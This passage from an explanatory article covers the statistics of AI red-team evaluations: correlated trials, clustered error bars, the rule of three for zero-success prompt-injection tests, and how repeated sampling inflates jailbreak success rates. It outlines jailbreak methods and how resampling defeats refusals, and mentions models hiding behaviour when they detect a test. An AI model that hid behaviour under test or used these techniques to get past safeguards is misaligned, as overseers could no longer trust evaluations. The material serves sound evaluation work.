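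A low correlation can still matter when clusters are large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers benchmark prompts written from a small number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 100 prompts give about as much information as 29 independent ones.

### Correlations in language-model studies

Jamil and Schmitt's counts of unsafe replies give a rough estimate of the correlation in real multi-turn conversations. The correlation between the first two replies in their medical scripts is about 0.32, some of it due to differences between models and scenarios. This is much lower than in the example, partly because many conversations that began safely turned unsafe at turn 2.

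Correlations tend to be higher when a model answers the same question repeatedly. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models to judge whether an answer agreed with a reference, ten times for each item. On the test set with equally many right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models and prompts, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. They calculated ρ separately for right and wrong answers, so the correlation isn't just a result of the judges telling the two apart. A red-teamer who asks a judge model about the same reply ten times, and gets "harmful" every time, may have little more evidence than after asking once.

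Repeating a test can add almost no information at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave each model 225 short scenarios, usually 30 times each, and treated each scenario as a cluster. In each one, the model had to choose between two defensible actions. They calculate that counting every run would inflate the sample from 225 to 6,750 and make the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, about 5.5 times too small. That is almost exactly the square root of 30, the factor that would apply if all 30 answers to each scenario were identical.

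Results on different questions can also be correlated if the questions share a source. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, tested models on 5,180 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance, which they had generated from 118 expert rules. They report an average ρ of 0.896 between questions from the same rule, a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130.

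Their other results suggest a weaker correlation. Their confidence intervals were 3.2 times wider when calculated from the rules instead of the questions. Since the width is proportional to the square root of the design effect, this implies a design effect of about 10, a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500. If ρ were near 0.9, models would usually get all of a rule's questions right or all of them wrong, but this happened for only 7.3% of rule-model combinations. The figure of 0.896 may instead be the reliability of a rule's average score, which is much higher than the correlation between two single questions.

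Even the weaker correlation changes how the results look. In a comparison of the two leading models, a test that treated the questions as independent gave a p-value of 0.15, meaning a gap at least this large would arise 15% of the time between equally good models. A test based on rules gave 0.51. Neither result is significant by the usual standard of 0.05, but only the first looks like weak evidence of a difference.

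### A wider margin does not correct the rate

Correcting for correlation widens the error margin but doesn't change the rate. The turn-level rate still partly measures how long the tester continued after the break, so a break at turn 9 instead of turn 2 would lower it from 4.5% to 1%.

With the late break, the estimate of ρ falls from 0.89 to 0.11, because the broken conversation now contains eight refusals and two harmful replies. The design effect falls to 2 and the effective sample size rises to 100, although the tester still held only 20 conversations. Whenever just one of the 20 conversations breaks, the design effect equals the number of harmful turns, so the correction reduces the repeated successes to one, out of about 22 trials with the early break and 100 with the late one. The success rate therefore still depends on when the conversation breaks.

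The tester's decisions about when to give up also affect the rate. Suppose the tester had abandoned the 19 unbroken conversations after three turns each but continued the broken one to turn 10. The log would have nine harmful turns out of 67, or 13.4%, even though the model would have behaved the same way. No error margin can correct this, because the tester chose the length of each conversation after seeing how it was going.

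### Ways to correct the margin

The simplest remedy is to record one result per conversation, such as whether it broke, and calculate the interval from those results. The exact interval tends to be wider than necessary, so *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends two alternatives for small samples. These are the Wilson interval, which is an approximation, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. For one break in 20 conversations, both run from about 1% to 24%. Recording one result per conversation discards what happened after the break, and the calculation still assumes that the conversations are independent.

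To measure the share of harmful turns in conversations of a fixed length, a tester can keep all the turns and calculate a clustered standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this method from the social sciences to language-model evaluation:

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ]

s_ic is the score of result i in cluster c, s̄ is the overall average and n is the total number of results. For each cluster, the formula adds up the deviations from the overall average and then squares the sum. The standard error grows if the deviations in a cluster all have the same sign, while unrelated deviations tend to cancel out.

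In the log, the deviations add up to 9 − 0.45 = 8.55 in the broken conversation and to −0.45 in each of the other 19. The formula gives a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if the turns were independent. The ratio of these two errors is three, which is the square root of the design effect.

Miller found similar ratios in ordinary tests of Anthropic's models. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one on DROP, a test with several questions about each passage of text, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a correlation ρ of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

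Miller also explains that averaging repeated answers into one score per question makes the result more precise, but pooling them as separate trials is wrong. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Using two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. The 1/ρ limit applies here again. The correlation is 1/3, so a question is never worth more than three independent results. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for analysing evaluations, can now do these calculations.

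Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. Testers usually turn them into an interval by going 1.96 standard errors either side of the rate. This relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT in Bowyer and colleagues' title), by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Twenty conversations with one break are too few for that approximation to be good. In the log, this method gives an interval from −4.1% to 13.1%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is too low, since if 25% of conversations broke and were as harmful as this one, about 22% of turns would be harmful. If no conversation had broken, the standard error would have been zero, even though 20 refusals don't prove that the model never fails.

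Bowyer and colleagues tested these intervals on simulated data with a known true rate. Even with 100 independent results, nominal 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With small clustered samples, both the ordinary and the clustered versions also contained it less than 95% of the time. Only a Bayesian method that models the clusters explicitly worked at every sample size, but the simulation favours it because the data came from the same model that the method assumes. Didenko and colleagues cite a common guideline that clustered methods need about 50 clusters. With only 11 to 20, tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

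Another option is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole conversations at random with replacement and takes the interval from the spread of the resulting rates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after training on narrow bad advice, uses cluster bootstraps that resample prompts instead of conversations. In one experiment, 27.7% of 2,100 replies to 83 prompts were misaligned, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. If the replies had been independent, the interval would have been about 25.8% to 29.6%.

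The bootstrap can't compensate for having too few broken conversations. In the log, about 36% of the new samples would leave out the only broken conversation and have a rate of zero. The interval for the share of conversations that break would run from 0% to 15%, well below the exact upper limit of 25%. If no conversations had broken, every sample would have a rate of zero.

Modelling the correlation directly avoids some of these problems. A beta-binomial model assumes that each conversation has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution whose spread depends on ρ. A mixed model is a regression that gives each conversation its own adjustment, and it can also adjust for goals or testers. Both models must estimate how much conversations differ, and in the log that estimate depends almost entirely on one conversation. The standard beta-binomial model also ignores the order of the turns,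 so it treats one refusal followed by nine harmful replies the same as nine harmful replies with a refusal in the middle.

Zhang and Martinez tried to estimate judges' error rates without using the human labels, which is harder than estimating a success rate. When their model assumed independent judgments, its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the true value in all 42 settings. Intervals from a beta-binomial version, which allows for correlation, contained the true value in 90% of the settings on the balanced test set, but in only 57% on a harder one. In simulations with ten judgments per item and a ρ of 0.9, the beta-binomial intervals for the total error rate contained the true value only 36% of the time. When repeated judgments are almost identical, they provide little information for separating the judge's errors from the true answers.

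### Four flagged prompts out of 328

Published results don't always give enough information to apply any of these methods. Kaur discusses an example from the model card that Anthropic published with Claude 2 in 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and sampled five replies to each, 1,640 in all. In four cases, it judged the model's response more harmful than a fixed reference refusal.

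If the prompt is the trial, the rate is 4 out of 328, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Kaur considers this rate informative, but points out that users receive replies, so the rate per reply matters more for a claim about deployment. The model card doesn't give the number of harmful replies. Dividing the four prompts by 1,640 replies would mix two units, like dividing nine captures by 20 conversations. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five replies was harmful, there could be anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful replies, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all replies.

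The model card does report that the model gave bad replies to one of the four prompts about half the time. This is far above the overall rate, which suggests that replies to the same prompt are substantially correlated. But one prompt isn't enough to estimate ρ. If the card had given the number of bad replies to each prompt, readers could have calculated the rate per reply, the correlation and the error margin.

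### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more recent test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It covered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in auto mode, where an automated check approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The testers used 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. They ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

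A tester who sees no successes can still calculate an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. It is roughly 3/n, so statisticians call this the rule of three. With 720 independent trials, the limit is about 0.4%. If every run of a scenario gives the same result, the 720 runs count as only 72 independent trials, and the limit is about 4%.

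The right limit lies between these two and depends on ρ, which a tester can't estimate when every result in the log is zero. The tester has to assume a value or take one from similar tests. For 72 scenarios with ten runs each, the table shows the limit under a beta-binomial model next to the limit from putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent trials.

| ρ between runs of a scenario | Effective sample size | Limit from the beta-binomial model | Limit from the effective sample size |
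|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 79 | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The last two columns differ because the effective sample size describes the variance of an average, while the limit depends on the chance of seeing no successes. Kaur warns against this shortcut because exact intervals require a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is usually neither whole nor a count of real trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual counts alongside one from a model that allows for clustering.

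The limits of 0.4% and 4% also suit different questions. The 0.4% limit applies to the average success rate of these particular 72 scenarios if the testers ran them again. It is valid as long as each run is a fresh, independent attempt, even if the scenarios differ in difficulty. For the success rate of new scenarios of the same kind, the number of scenarios matters much more, and the limit could be as high as 4%. Hurlbert's leaf bags involve the same distinction, between the rate at one spot and the rate at that depth.

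The same uncertainty affects the comparison in Anthropic's article. The attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the automatic review mode of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Those successes could have come from 42 different scenarios that each worked once, or from as few as five that worked almost every time. With 42 scenarios, chance could not plausibly explain the difference from zero. With five, the evidence would be much weaker, because even if the two systems were equally vulnerable, five scenarios that each worked against only one of them would all favour the same system one time in 16. The number of successes per scenario would settle this, but the article gives only the overall rates.

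Whichever limit applies, it covers only scenarios like those tested. Trajectory Labs had optimised all its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models it tested. Later that month, an outside researcher designed a new attack on auto mode that succeeded in most of a small number of tries (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*).

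## When separate conversations are independent

A new chat starts with an empty transcript, so a harmful reply in one conversation can't influence another the way it influences later turns of the same chat. But chat products do carry other information between conversations. Some of it, such as a standing instruction the user wrote months ago, stays the same in every trial and is part of the system under test. Results become dependent when earlier trials can change the information carried over, because the outcome of the tenth conversation may then depend on the first nine.

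### What survives a new chat

Memory is the most obvious link between separate conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. It uses only what seems relevant to a given reply, so two test conversations may receive different background. Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts, and it now saves information during a chat for use in the next one, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An older version updated a summary every 24 hours, so 20 test chats in one afternoon would probably have had the same memory. Now the second chat may already have notes from the first.

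Deleting old chats between trials doesn't solve this, because in both products a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from. In ChatGPT, a tester can open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized", which excludes memory, custom instructions and plugins, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. The other option, "Personalized", uses existing memories but adds none. This menu was new when the technology news site Notebookcheck reported on it in late August 2026. A log should therefore record the date and the option selected, since "temporary chat" alone could mean either.

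Claude's closest equivalent is an incognito chat, which neither reads nor adds to memory. But Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that personal preferences and custom styles still apply, so the tester has to clear those separately. In Gemini, a tester needs to turn off two settings. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes a Memory setting that draws on past chats, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a separate switch for information the user has asked Gemini to keep.

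Custom instructions are standing directions that apply to every chat. If they stay the same throughout a test, they don't make the results depend on one another, but the success rate then applies only to a chatbot with those instructions. If the tester edits them halfway through, the log mixes results from two configurations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* states in one passage that an edit applies to existing conversations and in another that it applies only to future ones. It is safest to turn customisation off in the settings before the first trial and leave it off.

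Developers also monitor accounts for misuse, so earlier tests can change how the system treats later ones. For certain GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI may run extra safety checks on every request from an account after a high volume of risky-looking cybersecurity or biology requests. The checks can apply across ChatGPT and Codex, and new risky activity prolongs them. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious API traffic can cause a whole organisation to temporarily lose access to some models, unless the organisation gives each user a separate identifier. Anthropic may also apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, according to its *Our Approach to User Safety*.

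Safeguards of this kind can make a success in one conversation lower the chance of success in the next. Suppose a model breaks in 20% of conversations on a fresh account, but the first break triggers checks that block every later attack. A tester who holds 20 conversations on one account will see at most one break, and the average success rate in such tests will be about 5%. With a separate account for each conversation, it would be 20%. Both rates can be correct, because the first describes one persistent user and the second describes many users who each try once.

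No setting turns these checks off, but a tester can ask the developer for separate test accounts or for access without account-level measures. If the developer provides neither, running the trials in random order at least prevents the checks from affecting one attack or goal more than another. The tester can then look for a fall in the success rate during the test. In either case, the tester should log every safety notice.

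Turning memory off also leaves some safety features in place. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use in rare, high-risk situations. In OpenAI's tests across multiple conversations, the updates that introduced the summaries improved safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In May 2026, the summaries covered only those subjects, though OpenAI was considering similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. A tester who pursues the same violent goal in 20 chats on one account may therefore get more cautious responses in the later chats.

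Safeguards can change which model answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that when automated checks block a request to Claude Fable 5.2, Claude's apps often pass it to a less capable Opus model, which then stays selected for the rest of the conversation. The checks read memory and files as well as the latest message, so material from an earlier trial can trigger the switch. The app labels replies from the other model, and a tester can turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a period when OpenAI rerouted some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, but only a test version of one program displayed a notice. Anyone testing with other programs could have attributed one model's refusals to another.

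Agents can also leave files behind. Gemini Spark, an agent from Google, saves code and notes on a remote computer and can use them in later chats. If it completes half of a harmful task in one trial, the next trial may start from the half-finished work. Testers should restore files, databases and browser logins to the same starting state before every trial. For Spark, they can clear the stored files and browser data in its settings.

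The tester's own software can also produce false repeats. Many test programs store each reply to avoid paying for the same request twice, so sending a prompt 20 times may return one reply and 19 copies of it. A program that sends the identifier of an earlier reply may reload an old conversation from the developer's server. To prevent both, the tester has to turn off reply storage in the test program and start each trial without an earlier reply's identifier.

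Even newly generated replies can be near-copies when the temperature is zero. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different completions. The variation came from how servers process requests in batches, and when the company removed that effect, all 1,000 completions were identical. Eighty different wordings may also all express the same refusal, so they needn't be 80 separate chances of harm. Raising the temperature adds variety but also changes the behaviour that the test measures. A model that answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time at a normal temperature will say "yes" almost every time at zero. Testers should therefore use the temperature at which the product runs.

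### Edited, regenerated and branched conversations

Some chats look new but already contain earlier messages. In ChatGPT, "Branch in a new chat" opens a parallel thread containing the whole conversation up to the point of branching, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature*. Editing an earlier message creates a similar fork, and regenerating a reply produces another answer to the same history. The history that two branches share is called their prefix.

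Branches from a shared prefix are independent samples only of what follows it. Suppose an attack takes two turns. Half the time, the model gives a vague first reply, and the attack then succeeds in 80% of cases. Otherwise the model firmly refuses, and the attack then succeeds in only 5%. Over many fresh conversations, the success rate is 42.5%. A tester who holds one conversation and branches it 20 times after the first reply will see about 16 successes or about one, depending on that reply. Either result is a reasonable estimate for its own prefix but a poor one for the attack as a whole. By the formula for effective sample size, the 20 branches give only as much information about the overall success rate as about 1.7 fresh conversations. The tester couldn't detect this problem from the log, because every branch has the same first reply.

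Testers also tend to branch from promising points. If a tester tries ten openings and makes 20 branches from the one that got furthest, the success rate applies only to that hand-picked prefix. Branching is more useful for studying what happens after a given point, such as how often a model recovers from a break. To measure this, a tester can make a few branches from each of several broken conversations and group the results by original conversation.

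Editing a message, unlike regenerating a reply, changes the input. If a tester rewrites the message at turn 3 after seeing a refusal, the two branches share turns 1 and 2 but test different messages. The tester also chose the new message because the original failed, so the edit is a step in a campaign rather than a repeat of the same trial.

### Independent given what

Whether two results are independent depends on what we already know. In the earlier example of easy and hard goals, one success raised the chance of another from 50% to 82%, because it suggested that the goal was easy. For someone who already knows that the goal is easy, the chance is 90% both before and after the first success. The results are therefore independent given the goal, but correlated when the goal is unknown. In general, results A and B are independent given a condition C if

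P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

Fresh replies to a fixed prompt can meet this condition. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, contrasts this with experiments on people, who can't completely forget their earlier thoughts before answering again. Wang divides the variation in a model's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

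Wang calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. Averaging more replies to each question reduces only the prediction noise. Fresh replies to the same ten jailbreaks can be independent as evidence about those ten but correlated as evidence about jailbreaks in general. The same applies to the repeated runs of Anthropic's 72 prompt-injection scenarios.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used mathematics problems generated from templates to measure how much a model's scores vary when the problems come from only a few sources. When each set had 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the scores between sets was 2.65 percentage points. When each set had ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.24 points. Intervals that treated the problems as independent stayed about as wide, so the proportion that contained the true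 score fell from 99% to 51%.

A tester can choose the right level for grouping results by asking what would change if someone repeated the study. Suppose four testers each write five prompts and try each prompt in ten fresh conversations, for a total of 200 conversations.

| What the rate should describe | What a repeat would change | Independent units |
|---|---|---|
| These 20 prompts | The replies | 200 conversations |
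| Prompts that these four testers would write | The prompts and replies | 20 prompts |
| Results that testers like these would get | The testers, prompts and replies | 4 testers |

The success rate is the same in every row, but its margin of error usually grows from one row to the next. The 200 conversations may give a precise rate for the 20 prompts, but four testers are too few to show much about testers in general.

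Correlation within groups doesn't always require a wider margin. Qiu sorted another set of mathematics problems into 35 groups by subject and difficulty, and estimated a correlation of 0.40 within groups. Ordinary intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when Qiu drew 12 whole groups at a time, but 99% of the time when every draw had the same mix of groups. Similarly, if a red-teaming test always includes ten weapons goals and ten fraud goals, the difference between those categories adds no uncertainty to the overall rate, because a repeat would have the same mix.

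### A campaign as one trial

In an adaptive campaign, the attempts depend on one another even if each takes place in a clean chat, because a tester remembers which wording nearly worked and an automated attacker can store it. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last, has run one trial. The probes aren't independent, and they don't all have the same chance of success, since the expert is trying to improve. To replicate the campaign, someone has to rerun the whole procedure from the start, with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Giving the second operator a list of prompts that worked the first time would count as sharing state.

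Kaur also calculates how much a failed campaign reveals about a model. There are two hypotheses, H₁, that the model poses an elevated risk, and H₀, that its risk is acceptable. The chance that the procedure elicits harm is q₁ if H₁ is true and q₀ if H₀ is true. A campaign therefore finds nothing with probability 1 − q₁ under H₁ and 1 − q₀ under H₀. The evidence from each failed replication, in bits, is

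|log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

One bit of evidence changes the odds between the hypotheses by a factor of two. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a campaign fails 10% of the time against a risky model and 90% of the time against an acceptable one. The ratio of these probabilities is 1/9, so a failed campaign gives 3.17 bits of evidence against elevated risk. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the chance of elevated risk is now 10%. Kaur compares this with a fixed set of prompts, each with a 0.1% chance of eliciting harm under H₁ and a 0.05% chance under H₀. About 4,400 such prompts, all without a harmful reply, would provide as much evidence.

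A procedure that often succeeds against risky models may still provide little evidence when it fails. If q₁ is 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85, five failed campaigns give only 2.92 bits in total, because the procedure breaks acceptable models almost as often as risky ones. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, a failure provides no evidence. Kaur objects that attack success rates measure only q₁.

To estimate q₁, a tester needs a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous capability. If the procedure succeeds against this model in nine out of ten campaigns, the exact 95% interval for q₁ runs from 55.5% to 99.7%. With q₀ fixed at 0.1, a failed campaign could then provide anywhere from 1.0 to 8.5 bits of evidence. Estimating q₀ is even harder because it requires a model that really is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀, which gives a lower bound on the evidence. The target may also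 detect the test and hide its behaviour when the control didn't. The estimate of q₁ would then be too high, and the failed campaign would provide less evidence than the formula implies.

Kaur multiplies the bits by the number of replications, so five failed campaigns with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 give 15.85 bits. This is correct only if the campaigns are independent given the hypothesis, which using a new operator doesn't guarantee. Suppose a procedure always works against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, and never works against the rest. Then q₁ and q₀ are 0.9 and 0.1, but once a campaign has failed against a model, every repeat will fail too, so five failures give the same 3.17 bits as one. Operators who use different methods can reduce this problem, but they are then no longer repeating quite the same procedure.

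### Using the information inside a campaign

Treating each campaign as one trial is safe if the campaigns themselves are independent, and for null results it can weaken the conclusion less than it seems to. If five campaigns of 100 probes each find nothing, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a campaign succeeds is 45%. Counting 500 independent probes instead gives a limit of 0.6% per probe. Although 0.6% sounds much more reassuring, the two limits imply the same risk from a whole campaign, because 100 independent probes with a 0.6% chance each would succeed at least once 45% of the time. The serious mistake is to mix the units, for example by multiplying the 3.17 bits from one failed campaign by its 100 probes to get 317 bits.

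Counting only campaigns can hide large differences in how hard models are to break. If five campaigns against one model each succeed at around the fifth probe, and five against another each succeed at around the ninetieth, the success rate is five out of five for both models, even though the second took about 18 times as many probes to break.

A tester can recover this information by estimating the hazard at each probe, as with the turns of a conversation. The probes don't have to be identical, because the hazard can change as the tester learns. The method assumes that the campaigns are comparable and, as before, that nobody gave up because the model seemed unbreakable.

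Another option is to model the correlation between probes. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model or generalised estimating equations, which estimate an average rate while allowing for related results within groups. The potential gain is large when the correlation is low. Ten campaigns of 100 probes would be worth about 170 independent probes at a correlation of 0.05, but only about 20 at a correlation of 0.5.

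These models need assumptions about how the probes are related. A mixed model that only gives each campaign its own adjustment assumes that any two results within a campaign are equally correlated, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains for groups of test questions. It also uses a single figure for how much campaigns differ, which is only an approximation if some are much more repetitive than others. Adaptive campaigns fit this model poorly because testers improve and neighbouring probes are often variations on one idea. Adding the probe number and attack strategy to the model can help, but the tester must then assume that they capture everything important about the earlier probes.

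Collecting new data requires weaker assumptions. After a campaign, the tester can fix the set of messages it produced and send each one in several fresh conversations. The new replies can be independent given those messages, however the tester found them. The new count has to exclude the original successes, because some of them were luck. If 100 messages each have a 5% chance of working, at least one will almost certainly work on the first try, but it will still have only a 5% chance on the next. The retest measures how well this campaign's messages work, but not how often another campaign would find messages as good.

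The results of a single campaign cannot show how much campaigns differ. Qiu demonstrated the equivalent problem with a programming test whose tasks come from 12 software projects. When all 40 tasks in a sample came from one project, a bootstrap that resampled projects produced intervals that essentially never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample. Qiu then estimated the correlation from ten other AI systems' results on the test and used it to widen the ordinary intervals, which then contained the true score about 95% of the time. A red-teamer could similarly use earlier campaigns to estimate how much results vary between operators. This estimate would be valid only if the new campaign used a similar mix of operators, methods and target models.

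## How repeated attempts at one goal raise the reported rate

A tester whose first attempt at a goal fails can try again. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request, sent 100 times, may get 99 refusals and one harmful answer. A study that allows more attempts per goal therefore tends to report a higher success rate, even if the attack and the model stay the same.

ASR@k is the share of goals that a tester reaches at least once in k attempts, so ASR@1 is the share reached with a single attempt at each. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that the attempts are independent. As with the rule of three, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

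ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per attempt | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |

A 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts, because 0.99³⁹² is only about 0.02. (The number 392 comes from a published study discussed below.)

The right k depends on the attacker. Someone who hides an instruction on a public web page gets one try at each AI agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and ASR@1 is 0.2%, the attack will work on about 20 of them. ASR@1000 is the better measure for someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions and can send 1,000 requests, provided they can recognise a correct answer and the developer doesn't block their account first.

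### A comparison of 392 attempts with one

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The other, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds a string of characters to the request and adjusts the string over 500 steps. Generation Exploitation scored 89% and Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored 31%, and Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

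Chouldechova and colleagues worked out how many replies each figure was based on. Huang and colleagues tested the rival method on one reply per request, using the final version of the string. For their own method, they collected eight replies in each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising reply for the judge to assess. The 89% for their own method is therefore close to an ASR@392, while the 31% for the rival method is an ASR@1. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would almost always count as a success with 392 replies, but almost never with one.

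A fairer test would have given both methods 392 tries, for instance by testing 392 of the 500 strings the rival method produced along the way. Generation Exploitation might still have won, but we can't tell from the published figures.

Chouldechova and colleagues then examined whether the settings mattered. For each of the same 100 requests, they collected 49 replies in each of the 49 settings, about 240,000 replies per model. On the 13B model, a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time in nearly every setting, and this rate changed only at the highest temperatures. But ASR@49 rose as the settings made the model's word choices more random.

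Both results can be true because randomness spreads the successes over more requests. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. ASR@1 is 20%, and so is ASR@49, since repeating a request never changes the outcome. If a higher temperature gives all 100 requests a 20% chance, ASR@1 is still 20%, but ASR@49 is almost 100%. The change in the real experiment was less extreme. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which was enough to produce a success over 49 tries. On the smaller 7B model, the success rate for single replies also rose noticeably with temperature, so the settings had some effect there even without repeated attempts.

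The same problem affected a larger study by Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They allowed each jailbreak about 50 attempts per goal but sent the plain baseline requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 31%, the best jailbreak 88%, and most of the others below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 plain requests to this model 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the best of k attempts show that the attack beats resampling with the plain request.

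Many of the requests behind the 83% weren't clearly harmful, so the figure doesn't mean that the model gave dangerous help with 83% of harmful goals. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. The case study is good evidence about how counting affects a success rate, but not about the safety of current models.

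Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent. If the model refuses all 50 attempts at a goal, the goal still has a 39% chance of counting as a success. Over 392 refusals, the chance is 98%, the same as for a model that actually complies 1% of the time. A tester can guard against this by having a person read the flagged replies for each goal until they find a real success.

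Readers can't always tell from a measure's name how many attempts it allows. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one of several jailbreaks reaches, while another uses it for the success rate of the single best jailbreak. Suppose 20 prompt templates each have an independent 10% chance of success on each of 100 goals. At least one template will succeed on about 88% of the goals, but the best single template will succeed on only about 16%. That template came first by luck, so its expected success rate on new goals is still 10%.

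### When some goals are harder than others

The formula assumes that every goal has the same chance of success. Real goals differ because developers train models to guard some subjects more strictly than others, and because some requests are easier to disguise. In the earlier example, half the goals had a 90% chance and half had a 10% chance, for an average of 50%. Putting 50% into the formula gives an ASR@2 of 75%. The true figure is 59%, the average of 99% for the easy goals and 19% for the hard ones.

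If pᵢ is the chance of success for goal i, the correct calculation applies the formula to each goal before averaging:

ASR@k = average over goals of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Averaging the chances first never gives a lower result, and it gives a higher one whenever goals differ and k is more than 1. This is because easy goals produce many of the successes that make up the average p, but ASR@k counts each goal only once, however many attempts succeed.

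Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a success rate of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The attacks came from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark described in the model's system card, Anthropic's public report on its capabilities and safety tests. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark from attacks that expert red-teamers had developed in a competition, keeping those that worked on several models.

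| Attempts | Reported rate | Rate if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, all hundred attempts would have failed for fewer than 1% of goals, but they failed for 37%. The three figures would be consistent if 37% of the goals could never be achieved and each attempt at the rest had about a 7.5% chance of success, which gives success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Other explanations are possible, since three figures aren't enough to determine how the chance of success varied across goals. Some of the attacks may also have been near-copies of one another, so that when one failed, the next was likely to fail too.

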